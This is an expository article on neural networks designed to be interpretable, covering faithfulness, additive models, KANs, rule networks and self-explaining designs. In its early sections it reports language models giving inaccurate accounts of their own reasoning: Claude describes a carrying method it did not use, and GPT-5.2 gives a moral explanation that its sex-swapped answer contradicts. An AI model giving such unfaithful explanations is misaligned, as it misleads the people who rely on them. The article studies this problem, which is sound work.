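# Neural networks designed to be interpretable: the main families and whether they are interchangeable

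## What interpretable by construction means

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings, called weights, arranged in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by its weights, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear function to the sums and passes the results to the next layer. The first list is the input, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and the last is the output, such as a probability for each species of bird. The numbers in between are the network's internal features. During training, a program repeatedly compares the network's outputs with known answers on many examples and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Nobody decides what an internal feature will represent, and many represent nothing a person could name.

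A trained network is therefore hard to read, even though it is easy to run. Much of the work on this problem uses post-hoc explanation, which applies a separate method to the trained network without changing it. Two popular post-hoc tools, LIME and SHAP, make small changes to the input, record how the output changes and estimate from this how much each part of the input mattered. The alternative is to build the network so that part of its own calculation is already in a readable form. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) lists several names for such designs, including "self-interpretable", "ante-hoc" and "inherently interpretable", and treats them as equivalent. "Interpretable by construction" is another name for the same kind of design.

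### The computation path

Calling a design interpretable does little to prove that it is. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) gives a usable test. A design passes if its readable components are part of the computation that turns input into output, so that changing them changes the output. An explanation that could be rewritten without changing the answer fails.

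A language model's written explanation can be plausible without describing how the model reached its answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes what happens inside the company's model, Claude, when it adds 36 and 59. One stream of computation estimates the total while a parallel one works out the last digit, and the two combine to give 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had reached the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. That method is correct, and most readers would accept the explanation, but Claude produced it after the answer, so changing the explanation would not have changed the answer.

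In a contrasting example from the same article, Claude outputs "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state where Dallas is located. When the researchers replaced its internal features for Texas with those for California, the output changed to "Sacramento", so these features are plainly on the path to the output. Claude is still not interpretable by construction, because finding the features took a separate tool and a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words, and the tool captured only a fraction of the computation. Almost any internal number in a network has some influence on the output, but the criterion requires that the *readable* part have this influence and be there by design. Gao and colleagues accordingly class experiments like the Dallas one as post-hoc, though they grant that these describe the computation better than methods that use only inputs and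 outputs.

Reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer is a harder case. The model generates each piece of text based on the text so far, so the written steps could shape the answer. To test this, Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took questions that a model had answered correctly in several steps, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue from there. With Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small open model, the corruption led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials on school mathematics and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. These figures are not quite comparable, because the mathematics trials altered numbers and the others altered statements. But the gap remained when they tested both kinds of corruption at both levels of difficulty. Altered statements led to a wrong answer in 6.5% of the school mathematics trials, and altered numbers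 did so in 64.5% of trials on harder arithmetic. So even when a readable step comes between the question and the answer, it can have almost no effect on the answer if the question is easy.

Gao and colleagues also accept hybrid designs in which some information bypasses the readable part through a residual pathway, which makes the explanation less complete. Meeting their criterion shows only that the readable part has some influence on the output, not how much of the output it accounts for.

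### Faithfulness, simulatability and intervention

Swapping Texas for California was an intervention, in which the researchers set an internal quantity to a value they chose and observed how the output changed. Interventions test whether a component affects the output, but they don't show whether a description of the component is right. The field calls this second property faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes the computation that produced the output.

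Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They imagine a system that highlights words in a text as its supposed reasons. It highlights random content words when it is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon do better with the highlights than without them, because they learn that highlighted punctuation means an error. Yet the highlights don't reflect how the system reached its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that neither users' performance nor their opinion of an explanation can measure faithfulness. They also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simpler than the model loses something.

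Researchers can't observe a model's "reasoning" directly, so they use proxies to measure how closely an explanation matches it. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), these proxies rest on different assumptions, and their results vary across tasks and models.

Simulatability is the degree to which a person who has the explanation can predict what the model will do. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, gives a stricter version in which the explanation is the model itself: a person should be able to take the input and the weights and work through every calculation in reasonable time. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, put a number on the looser version. They gave a predictor one of a model's answers and asked it to guess the model's answer to a slightly different question, with and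 without the model's own explanation. Their score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 84%, the score is 0.04 ÷ 0.20, or 20%. Across 18 language models and 7,000 pairs of questions, scores ranged from 11% to 37%. About 5 to 15% of explanations were so misleading that every predictor guessed wrong. In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 faced a dilemma about a car and two groups of pedestrians. It chose to let the car drive on into four men, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it chose to swerve.

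By the definitions above, the score measures simulatability, although Mayne and colleagues present it as a measure of faithfulness. Five other language models made the predictions in place of a person. The score does not depend on whether the explanation took part in the computation, and the experimenters even randomized whether the explanation came before or after the answer.

An explanation can therefore help people predict a model's output without being part of the computation that produces it. Conversely, a complete printout of a network's weights is a faithful account of its computation, but no person could predict anything from it. Lipton argues that even models with a reputation for clarity, such as linear models, rule lists and decision trees, may be less transparent than a compact neural network if they are large enough. Interventions can also succeed when both other properties are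 missing. Setting an arbitrary internal number to zero may well change the output without telling the experimenter anything readable. Jia and Mu say that a written step can change the answer without describing the model's internal computation.

### Backbone, encoding map and composition map

Most designs have the same three parts, as described in *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (Barbiero, 2026). A backbone turns the raw input *x* into internal features *z*, an encoding map turns *z* into units *c* that a person is meant to read, and a composition map turns *c* into the prediction *y*.

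*x* → *z* → *c* → *y*

In a network that identifies birds, for example, the backbone is an ordinary image network that reduces the photograph to a few hundred numbers, *z*. In one kind of design, the encoding map computes a score for each of a list of concepts, which are properties with human names such as "striped wing". Each score is a weighted sum of the numbers in *z*, passed through a function that maps it to the range from 0 to 1. Another kind of design compares *z* with prototypes, which are stored reference examples, and outputs the similarities. Barbiero's illustration uses the concept "round", with an apple and a ball as positive examples and a book and a fridge as negative ones. An input closer to the book and the fridge gets a score near zero.

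The composition map is usually linear. It multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds the results, so a person can see, for example, that "striped wing" added 1.8 points to one species' total and subtracted 0.4 from another's. A neural additive model instead passes each unit through its own small network before adding, so each unit's contribution is a curve that a person can plot.

From *c* onwards, the explanation and the computation are the same thing. Someone who sets "striped wing" to zero and redoes the sum gets exactly the prediction that the network would give. Before *c*, the backbone is as opaque as any other image network, so explaining why "striped wing" came out at 0.9 requires post-hoc methods. The designers chose the name "striped wing". Training on labelled pictures pushes the score to agree with that label, but the score may respond to the foliage that striped birds tend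 to sit in. Ji and colleagues similarly warn that, in networks that compute a contribution for each input, a separate structure for contributions does not make them meaningful, and without further constraints the values may encode spurious correlations.

In most cases, therefore, "interpretable" describes part of a network, and the size of that part depends heavily on the data. When the inputs are already meaningful quantities, such as age or blood pressure, a design can omit the backbone and use *x* as *c*. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish fully interpretable models, whose whole calculation a person can follow, from partially interpretable ones, and generally prefer fully interpretable models for tabular data. The three-part scheme fits less well when the interpretable part is the pattern of connections, as in networks that keep only a few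 of their connections.

### Rudin's argument and the question of accuracy

The case for building networks this way owes much to Rudin (2018), *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Rudin was thinking of courts and hospitals, and of post-hoc explanations in which a second, simpler model imitates the first. Rudin argues that a perfect imitation could replace the original, so the imitation must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the original on 90% of cases, it misdescribes the other 10%, and a judge or doctor cannot tell which cases those are.

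Even an imitation that agrees with a model's outputs can be wrong about how the model produced them. Models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again mostly use age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data, so an imitation that uses race can reproduce the predictions quite well. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS, a proprietary risk score widely used in the US justice system, with a linear model that depended on race, and inferred that COMPAS depended on race too. Rudin thinks this inference was mistaken for that reason. A model of three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, predicted rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person.

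The argument applies in full to a list of three rules, which has no backbone. It is weaker for a network that processes photographs, because any account of how the pixels became a concept score is again an explanation from outside the network. Jacovi and Goldberg also caution that inherent interpretability is only a claim until someone has tested it. Researchers had treated attention weights, the numbers that set how much each word in a text counts at a given step, as inherently interpretable, but later experiments cast doubt on that.

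Rudin answers the most common objection, that readable parts reduce accuracy, by calling the necessary trade-off a myth and citing a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. In that project, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while understanding the results and correcting the data brought much larger gains. Later evidence mostly supports Rudin for tables of meaningful variables. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025), a systematic review, found no consistent winner between neural networks and models that add up one curve per input. Networks tended to do better on datasets that were larger or had more variables, but their advantage has narrowed over time. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) points out that additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends on many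 inputs acting in combination.

Researchers disagree more about images and text. Rudin and colleagues accept that neural networks have the advantage there but maintain that interpretable ones lose no accuracy. Gao and colleagues report drawbacks. Forcing a prediction through a fixed list of concepts often lowers accuracy, because the list leaves out information that the task needs, and networks with few connections lose capability and are hard to scale up. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026), which treats interpretability as a kind of agreement between model and user, calls the trade-off an artefact of design and presents language models that match their opaque equivalents. That result shows that at least some designs can avoid the trade-off, but not that the designs most people use do.

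### The main families

Ji and colleagues sort the designs by the form of the explanation into attribution, function, concept, prototype and rule. Gao and colleagues, writing about language models, add networks that are readable because of their separate modules or sparse connections. Combining the two lists, and grouping rules with other explicit functions, gives five families.

| Family | What a person can read | Question it answers | What stays hidden |
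|---|---|---|---|
| Curves, formulas and rules | A curve for each input, a formula or a list of rules | What curve or rule links this input to the output? | Little, if the inputs are meaningful and the model is small; in deep stacks of curves, their joint effect |
| A different linear model for each input | The weight on each input feature in this one case | Which inputs counted here, and how much? | How the network arrived at these weights, and what they would be for another input |
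| Concept bottlenecks | Scores for named concepts, and usually the weight on each | Which concept drove the prediction? | How the backbone produced the scores, and what else they carry besides the named concept |
| Prototype networks | Similarities to stored examples | Which example does this input resemble? | The features on which the similarity rests |
| Sparse and modular networks | The few connections or modules in use | Which connections did the work? | What the remaining units mean, since sparsity alone does not give them a clear meaning |

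## Networks read as curves, formulas or rules

Tables of meaningful quantities, such as age or income, need no backbone, and statisticians have built additive models for them since the 1980s. An additive model gives each input a function of its own and adds up the results:

*F*(*x*) = *f*₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₙ(*x*ₙ)

Here *f*₀ is a constant, and every other *f* can be plotted as a curve showing its input's contribution at each value. The first additive models used splines, which are smooth curves made of short polynomial pieces joined end to end. *Neural Additive Models* (Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues, 2020) replaced each spline with a small neural network that receives only one input, and trained all the networks together. A graph of a function with one input shows everything about it, so nobody needs to look inside the networks.

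### One curve per input

Suppose a bank wants to predict whether an applicant will fail to repay a loan. The constant *f*₀ is −1.5. The applicant has a 12-year credit history, where the first curve reads −0.6. They use 80% of their available credit, where the second curve reads +0.9, and they have missed two payments, where the third curve reads +0.7. The total is:

−1.5 − 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.7 = −0.5

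The logistic function, 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*F*)), turns this total into a probability of 38%. If the third curve is at −0.3 for zero missed payments, the same applicant with a clean record would have a total of −1.5 and a probability of 18%. This calculation doesn't require the other curves, because the effect of missed payments on the total doesn't depend on the other inputs.

Agarwal and colleagues shift each curve so that it averages zero over the training data, and adjust the constant to match. Otherwise the heights of the curves would be arbitrary, because adding 5 to one curve and subtracting 5 from another changes no predictions. In their model of California house prices, the curve for longitude jumps sharply around San Francisco and Los Angeles. They call such graphs an exact description of how the model computes a prediction, and this is true of the model. To show how well the data support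 a curve, they train several copies of the model, plot all the curves on one graph and shade each region by how much data it contains. The copies disagree most where there are few examples.

A purely additive model can't make missed payments count more for people who are close to their credit limit. That requires pairwise terms, *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ), which a person can read as a heat map. If the pairwise term for credit use and missed payments adds 0.4 for the applicant above, the total becomes −0.1 and the probability 48%.

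The number of possible terms grows quickly. With 30 inputs there are 30 curves, 435 pairs and 4,060 triples. Most neural versions therefore stop at pairs, and *SCAN* (2026) points out that they miss any important interaction among three or more inputs. Adding pairs can improve accuracy but may make predictions harder to interpret, according to the documentation for *dnamite* (2025), a software package for neural additive models. A common compromise is to fit the single curves first and then add only the pairs that most reduce the remaining error.

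### Several readings of the same function

Pairwise terms also make the curves ambiguous. Take two inputs that are each 0 or 1, and a model that outputs 1 only when both are 1. The obvious way to write it is *x*₁*x*₂, which is all interaction and has no single-input curves. But the following is also true:

*x*₁*x*₂ = 0.25 + 0.5(*x*₁ − 0.5) + 0.5(*x*₂ − 0.5) + (*x*₁ − 0.5)(*x*₂ − 0.5)

When both inputs are 1, each of the four terms on the right is 0.25, and they add up to 1. When only *x*₁ is 1, the terms are 0.25, 0.25, −0.25 and −0.25, which add up to 0. The two sides are always equal, but a reader would conclude from the left side that neither input has an effect of its own, and from the right side that each input adds 0.5.

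Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, propose a convention for choosing between such readings. A pairwise term may contain only what single-input curves can't express, which means that every row and column of its table must average zero. Their algorithm, called purification, moves any other average into the curves. For *x*₁*x*₂, the table starts with a 1 in one corner and 0 everywhere else:

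1. The row for *x*₁ = 1 averages 0.5, so the algorithm subtracts 0.5 from that row and adds it to the *x*₁ curve.
2. The columns now average −0.25 and +0.25, and these amounts move to the *x*₂ curve.
3. The *x*₁ curve averages 0.25, which moves to the constant.

The result is the right side of the equation above, and no prediction has changed. The same procedure gives "*x*₁ or *x*₂" exactly the same single-input curves. After purification, "and" and "or" differ only in the constant, which is 0.75 for "or", and in the sign of the interaction.

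These averages gave equal weight to all four combinations. If each input is independently 1 in 90% of cases, the same function becomes:

0.81 + 0.9(*x*₁ − 0.9) + 0.9(*x*₂ − 0.9) + (*x*₁ − 0.9)(*x*₂ − 0.9)

The effect of each input on its own has risen from 0.5 to 0.9, although the model has not changed. Purification therefore gives a single reading of the model for each data distribution, and readers can learn little from a published curve unless they know which distribution it assumes.

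Lengerich and colleagues trained additive models to imitate COMPAS, the risk score that ProPublica investigated. Many single-input effects in one kind of model had the opposite sign to those in the others. Purification made the models more similar, but the strength of the effects still varied with the assumed distribution. In a model of California house prices, the unpurified heat map of latitude and longitude showed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. *Tensor Product Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model* (2025) builds the zero-average condition into the network and reports that earlier neural additive models without it learn unstable components.

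Purification can't help when the inputs are correlated. If a table lists height in both centimetres and inches, a model can put the whole effect on either column or split it in any proportion. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, show a subtler case with simulated data. The outcome depended directly on three inputs, one of which, *X*₅, was roughly the square of a fourth, *X*₃. A neural additive model given the correct three inputs had an average error of 0.528. With *X*₃ in place of *X*₅, the error was 0.539, and repeated runs varied by about 0.01. Someone who saw only the second model would find a clear curve for *X*₃, which had no direct effect on the outcome.

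One proposed remedy penalises correlation between the curves during training. Zhang and colleagues tried it and found that the curves became less correlated but still depended on each other non-linearly. They suggest showing experts several models of nearly equal accuracy instead of one. This seems right, since each model's curves are faithful to that model, and the data don't determine which model to prefer.

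### Curves on the connections

A Kolmogorov-Arnold network, or KAN, can represent interactions among any number of inputs using only one-variable curves. It is named after a theorem by Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold, which shows that any continuous function of several variables on a bounded region can be built from one-variable functions and addition. Earlier researchers had mostly dismissed the theorem as useless for machine learning because the curves it requires may be jagged or even fractal. In *KAN*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) argued that functions in science are usually less irregular, and that using more layers than the theorem does would allow smoother curves.

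In a KAN, each connection has its own trainable spline instead of a weight, and each unit only adds. With one hidden layer, the output is:

*y* = Σ_q Φ_q( Σ_p φ_qp(*x*_p) )

The inner curves φ transform the inputs, each hidden unit *q* adds up its own set of transformed inputs, and the outer curves Φ transform those sums. Without the hidden layer, the network is an additive model.

Liu and colleagues show how to turn a KAN into a formula, using data generated from exp(sin(π*x*) + *y*²). Their network starts with two inputs, five hidden units and one output, which makes 15 curves. During training, a penalty pushes the curves towards zero and the network towards relying on only a few of them. A pruning step then removes hidden units whose incoming or outgoing curves are all close to zero. This leaves one hidden unit and three curves, which look like a sine wave, a parabola and an exponential.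 The user replaces each curve with the function it resembles, and further training adjusts the scales and shifts. The result is 1.0e^(1.0*y*² + 1.0 sin(3.14*x*)), which is the original formula.

The KAN team also claimed better accuracy. On 15 special functions from mathematics and physics, KANs had lower errors than ordinary networks with the same number of parameters (adjustable numbers). The team's theory predicts that a KAN's error falls with the fourth power of its size if the function has a smooth representation of this kind. In a talk at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, the team acknowledged that such a representation may not exist, and that training may not find it if it does.

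Later comparisons were less favourable. *KAN or MLP* (Yu, Yu and Wang, 2024) compared KANs with ordinary networks that had the same number of parameters or used the same amount of computation. Ordinary networks won on six of eight general machine-learning datasets and all eight image datasets. KANs won on seven of eight formula-fitting tasks when the parameters were equal, but this lead mostly disappeared when the computation was equal. Ordinary networks with splines as their non-linear functions matched or beat KANs on every formula. The advantage therefore seems to come from the splines, which a designer can use without putting a curve on every connection.

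In a newer comparison, *Is the Statistical Advantage Worth the Cost?* (2026), however, Toledo, Jacinto and colleagues found KANs more accurate than ordinary networks on 9 of 12 tabular datasets, by 1.8 percentage points on average over all 12. On a dataset about proteins in yeast, the KAN scored 47.6% and the ordinary network 39.5%, but the KAN had 9,352 parameters and the ordinary network 586, and neither was tuned. The result shows that a KAN can beat a much smaller network with the same layer widths, but it is weak evidence about which design is better. In *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction* (2026), the best KAN was much smaller than the best ordinary network and trained faster, but it was slightly and consistently less accurate.

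Conversion to a formula is also less reliable than it appears in the worked example. The standard method fits each curve separately to a list of candidate functions, and over a limited range several candidates often fit almost equally well. Sovrano, Losavio and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, tested this method on ten physics formulas and found that small changes in the settings often produced a different formula. They got better results by trying each candidate inside the whole network, retraining briefly and keeping the one that gave the lowest overall error. On one formula, this cut the median squared error from 69.4 to 0.64. Methods of this kind did best on seven of the ten formulas, and separate fitting with a different type of curve did best on the other three.

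An additive model with eight inputs has eight curves to read. A KAN with eight inputs and the two hidden layers of 16 units each that Toledo and colleagues used has 128 + 256 + 16 = 400. A KAN's curves are also harder to interpret. Each graph in an additive model plots a named input against its contribution to the answer, whereas the horizontal axis in the later layers of a KAN is a sum that has no name. A reader also can't tell from a first-layer curve whether raising an input will raise the output, because that depends on the slopes of all the later curves, which depend on the other inputs.

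A KAN can multiply *x* and *y* by halving the difference between (*x* + *y*)² and *x*² + *y*², but even this takes six curves, and few people would recognise a product from the graphs. A KAN is therefore readable when pruning leaves only a few curves or when conversion produces a short formula. Otherwise, each curve is visible, but the whole network is about as hard to follow as an ordinary one. Gao and colleagues cite evidence that larger KANs also become slow and unstable to train and less accurate than ordinary networks.

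### Trees, logic gates and rules

Rules are easier to put into words than curves. *Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, 2026) reviewed 273 studies that combine deep learning with symbolic methods and found that rule sets and decision trees were the most common form of explanation. Few of the studies tested their explanations on people.

The main obstacle is training, which relies on small adjustments that each reduce the error a little. A rule such as "age over 60" jumps from false to true, so a slight shift in the threshold usually changes no prediction and doesn't show which way to move it. Ji and colleagues say this is why ordinary decision trees can't be trained as part of a neural network. The usual solution is to replace the jump with a gradual change during training.

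A soft decision tree divides each case between the branches at every branching point. For the test "age over 60", it might send 60% of a 62-year-old's case down the "yes" branch and 40% down the "no" branch. The prediction is the average of the values at the ends of the branches, weighted by how much of the case reaches each one. Some soft trees test a weighted sum of all the inputs at every branching point, which makes them more flexible but much harder to read.

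A logic-gate network applies the same idea to operations such as "and" and "or". If *a* and *b* are numbers between 0 and 1, "*a* and *b*" becomes *ab*, and "*a* or *b*" becomes *a* + *b* − *ab*. Each unit starts as a mixture of the 16 possible operations on two true-or-false inputs. Training adjusts each operation's share of the mixture, and at the end the unit keeps only the operation with the largest share. Rule layers learn longer rules in a similar way, with one trainable weight for each condition a rule might include. The conditions can be columns of a table or concept scores such as "striped wing".

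For example, a unit might learn a rule for deciding which patients need a follow-up appointment. Its inputs are soft versions of "blood pressure over 140" and "age over 60", and it begins as half "and", half "or". One training example is a young patient with high blood pressure who needed no follow-up. "And" gives this patient a lower score than "or", so the training program shifts some weight towards "and". After many examples, the unit is 70% "and" and 30% "or".

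A new patient is 58 and has a blood pressure of 150. With gentle slopes, the blood pressure test gives 0.88 and the age test gives 0.40. "And" gives 0.88 × 0.40 = 0.35, and "or" gives 0.88 + 0.40 − 0.35 = 0.93. The unit's output is 0.7 × 0.35 + 0.3 × 0.93 = 0.52, just enough for a follow-up. Rounding then turns the unit into the rule "blood pressure over 140 and age over 60", under which the same patient gets no follow-up.

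Rounding discarded the facts that the patient was close to the age threshold and that the unit was still 30% "or". In a deeper network, the rounded result feeds into further rules, so errors can build up. Designers reduce this loss of information by making the slopes steeper during training, penalising even mixtures and retraining after rounding.

Sovrano and colleagues tested a version of this on KANs, with a mixture of 25 candidate functions on every connection. Their program gradually cut the candidates to five, kept the one with the largest share and rechecked that choice against the other four inside the full network. At their standard settings, it still failed to produce a usable result for two of the ten formulas. They suspect that it discarded good candidates before the shares had settled. Because all their results include the recheck, the figures don't show how much accuracy was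 lost by rounding each mixture to its largest function.

It also matters whether the rounded rule or the soft network makes the predictions. If the rule does, the explanation is exact, and ordinary testing will reveal any loss of accuracy. If the network does and people see only the rule, the rule is an imitation of the model, and Rudin's objection to imitations applies. The same is true of a formula extracted from a KAN.

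### Accuracy on tabular data

Agarwal and colleagues' original results showed both the strength and the weakness of additive networks. In predicting deaths in intensive care, their model had an AUC of 0.830, against 0.832 for an unrestricted neural network and 0.791 for logistic regression. AUC measures how well a model's scores separate two classes, and 1 is perfect. On California house prices, however, their model's error was 14% higher than the unrestricted network's. This is probably partly because their model had no pairwise terms, and house prices depend on latitude and longitude together.

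*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compares six models on 40 datasets, 24 real and 16 synthetic. One is the explainable boosting machine, an additive model that builds its curves from many small decision trees instead of neural networks. The table gives each model's average rank, where 1 would mean best on every dataset.

| Model | What a person can read | Average rank |
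|---|---|---|
| Explainable boosting machine | Curves and pairwise heat maps | 2.75 |
| LightGBM | Very little: many trees added together | 2.80 |
| XGBoost | Very little: many trees added together | 3.20 |
| RuleFit | A weighted list of rules | 3.85 |
| Compact model, variant A | A small model with a limit on complexity | 3.85 |
| Compact model, variant R | A small model with a limit on complexity | 4.55 |

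On the real datasets alone, LightGBM had the highest average AUC, 0.9094, and the explainable boosting machine had 0.9080. A difference that small would rarely justify giving up the curves. The compact models fell further behind, trailing the leaders by 0.6 to 1.4 points of AUC on average. The variant that trailed the explainable boosting machine by 1.4 points did worse than it on 29 datasets and better on 9.

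None of the leading models in this comparison is a neural network. Boosted trees generally beat deep networks on tabular data, according to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures*, so they are usually a harder benchmark than an unrestricted network. But in *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (2026), neural additive models that learn which inputs to use were the most accurate additive models on two datasets with 4,296 and 5,000 inputs. Neural additive models are also easier to train together with other neural components, which is difficult with boosted trees.

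*XNNTab* (2025) makes the hidden features of a tabular network readable instead of giving each input a curve. It beat other interpretable models on nearly all its datasets, equalled XGBoost on two and was slightly behind it on another. Its comparison with other recent neural networks is weaker evidence, because their scores come from papers that used different training procedures.

### Inputs that mean little on their own

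All these results come from data with named columns. Agarwal and colleagues note that additive models, linear models and shallow trees are interpretable only if their inputs are. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and an additive model would need a curve for each. The curve for one pixel would show how the prediction changes with the brightness of one spot, which might be a wing in one photograph and sky in the next. A short, exact rule about the same pixel would be just as uninformative.

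Text poses a similar problem. Language models read tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a token's effect depends on the tokens around it. "Good" counts in favour of a film unless "not" comes before it. A pairwise term can handle "not good", but not a sentence whose last clause reverses everything before it. Gao and colleagues say that additive models were insufficient for complex language tasks.

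One response is to use curves only for the inputs that suit them. *Neural Additive Image Model* (2024) uses a curve for each tabular input and adds one term for the whole image. In a model of house prices, that term would show how much the photograph added to the estimate, but no simple graph could show how the amount depends on the photograph.

The more common response is to have a backbone network turn pixels or tokens into a smaller set of units, then apply the curves or rules to those units. Ji and colleagues note that many image models assign contributions to extracted features, then trace them back to pixels using an approximation. The curves or rules are as readable as they would be for a table, but if the score for "striped wing" partly responds to foliage, every rule that uses the score does too.

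## Networks that act as a different linear model for each input

Instead of replacing pixels or words with other units, a designer can let their weights change from one input to the next. For any given input *x*, the network's output is then a weighted sum of the input's features:

*f*(*x*) = *W*(*x*)*x* = *w*₁(*x*)*x*₁ + *w*₂(*x*)*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ(*x*)*x*ₙ

The contribution of feature *i* is its weight for this input times its value, *w*ᵢ(*x*)*x*ᵢ, and the contributions add up exactly to the score *f*(*x*). If *f*(*x*) is the score for "wren", colouring each pixel by its contribution shows which parts of the photograph raised the score.

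### Exact weights that explain little

Any function *g* can be written as a linear model whose weights depend on the input. For example, *x*₁ can have the weight *g*(*x*)/*x*₁ and every other feature a weight of zero. The weighted sum then equals *g*(*x*) whenever *x*₁ isn't zero, but the weights don't show how *g* uses the features.

Ordinary networks come close to the form without anyone intending it. Many use ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Once the input has determined which units are zero, only multiplication and addition remain, so the network is linear around that input. Take this small network:

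*f*(*x*) = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂) − ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂)

At (2, 1), both brackets are positive, so the function reduces to (*x*₁ + *x*₂) − (*x*₁ − *x*₂) = 2*x*₂, with weights (0, 2) and output 2. At (1, 2), the second bracket is negative, which leaves *x*₁ + *x*₂, with weights (1, 1) and output 3. Both sets of weights give the exact output, but the change from one to the other is abrupt. The first feature contributes nothing at (1.01, 1) and 1 out of 2.01 at (1, 1.01), although the outputs at these two points differ by only 0.01.

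The weights also don't show how the output would change if a feature were set to zero. At (2, 1) the first feature has a weight of 0, so small changes to it have no effect, but setting it to zero lowers the output from 2 to 1 because the second bracket becomes negative.

Most real networks also add constants, called biases, in each layer, so their form is *W*(*x*)*x* + *b*(*x*), where *b*(*x*) does not belong to any feature. Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023) found in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* that in some small image networks this term made up most of the difference between the scores of the top two classes. A map of pixel contributions would leave out most of the reason for such a network's choice.

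Designers therefore have to constrain the weights. Ji and colleagues treat self-explaining networks, B-cos networks and attention as versions of the same form with different constraints.

### Self-explaining neural networks

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, wanted similar inputs to have similar explanations. Their design is:

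*f*(*x*) = *θ*₁(*x*)*h*₁(*x*) + … + *θ*ₖ(*x*)*h*ₖ(*x*)

One part of the network computes a small number of features, *h*, and another, usually larger, computes their coefficients, *θ*. The features can be the columns of a table, but for images the network learns them. During training, another network reconstructs the image from the features, which helps them retain important information. A penalty also keeps most features near zero for each image. Nobody names the features in advance, so a person has to infer what each one means from the training images that activate it most. In a network for handwritten digits, one feature seemed to respond to diagonal strokes, which are common in 7s, and another to stylised 2s.

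Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that, without further constraints, this model would be "surely no more interpretable than" any deep network. They add a stability penalty. If the coefficients really belonged to a fixed linear model around *x*, a small change in the features would change the output by *θ* times that change. The penalty measures how far the network departs from this:

‖∇*f*(*x*) − *θ*(*x*)ᵀ*J*(*x*)‖

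Here ∇*f*(*x*) lists how fast the output changes with each input, and *J*(*x*) lists how fast each feature changes with each input. Training minimises the prediction error plus *λ* times the penalty, so a larger *λ* emphasises stability more.

The penalty encourages stability but doesn't guarantee it, because it measures only how closely the coefficients match the slope of the output at each training input. In the ReLU example, if the features are *x*₁ and *x*₂, the coefficients (0, 2) and (1, 1) are exactly the slopes on either side of the line *x*₁ = *x*₂. The penalty is therefore zero everywhere except on the line itself, where there is no single slope, but the coefficients still jump at the line. A self-explaining network normally computes *θ* with a continuous function, so its coefficients can't jump, but they can change steeply between training examples.

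In the experiments, the penalty made explanations more consistent for two people in the COMPAS data whose records differed only in race. Across several datasets, the coefficients were also more stable under worst-case small changes to the input than explanations from LIME, SHAP and other post-hoc methods. Accuracy on handwritten digits was 99.1% without the penalty and 98.7% at its strongest setting, but digits are an easy test. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a self-explaining network reached 78.6%, which was typical for its size but well below the 93% of a larger standard network.

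The stability score divides the change in the coefficients by the change in the features, so unstable features don't worsen a model's score. Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019) exploited this in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*. They altered the pixels of an image of a 9 until its learned features resembled those of a 2, while the network still predicted 9 and the coefficients hardly changed.

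### B-cos networks

Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, changed the network's arithmetic instead of adding a penalty. Without a bias, an ordinary unit's weighted sum equals:

*w* · *x* = ‖*w*‖ ‖*x*‖ cos(*x*, *w*)

The double bars give the length of a list of numbers, treated as an arrow in space. The cosine is 1 if two arrows point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. A B-cos unit fixes the length of *w* at 1 and raises the size of the cosine to a power, B:

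output = ‖*x*‖ · |cos(*x*, *w*)|^B · sgn(cos(*x*, *w*))

The last factor is 1 or −1 and restores the cosine's sign. With B = 2 and an input of length 1, a cosine of 0.9 gives an output of 0.81, and a cosine of 0.3 gives 0.09. The better-aligned unit's cosine is 3 times as large as the other's, but its output is 9 times as large.

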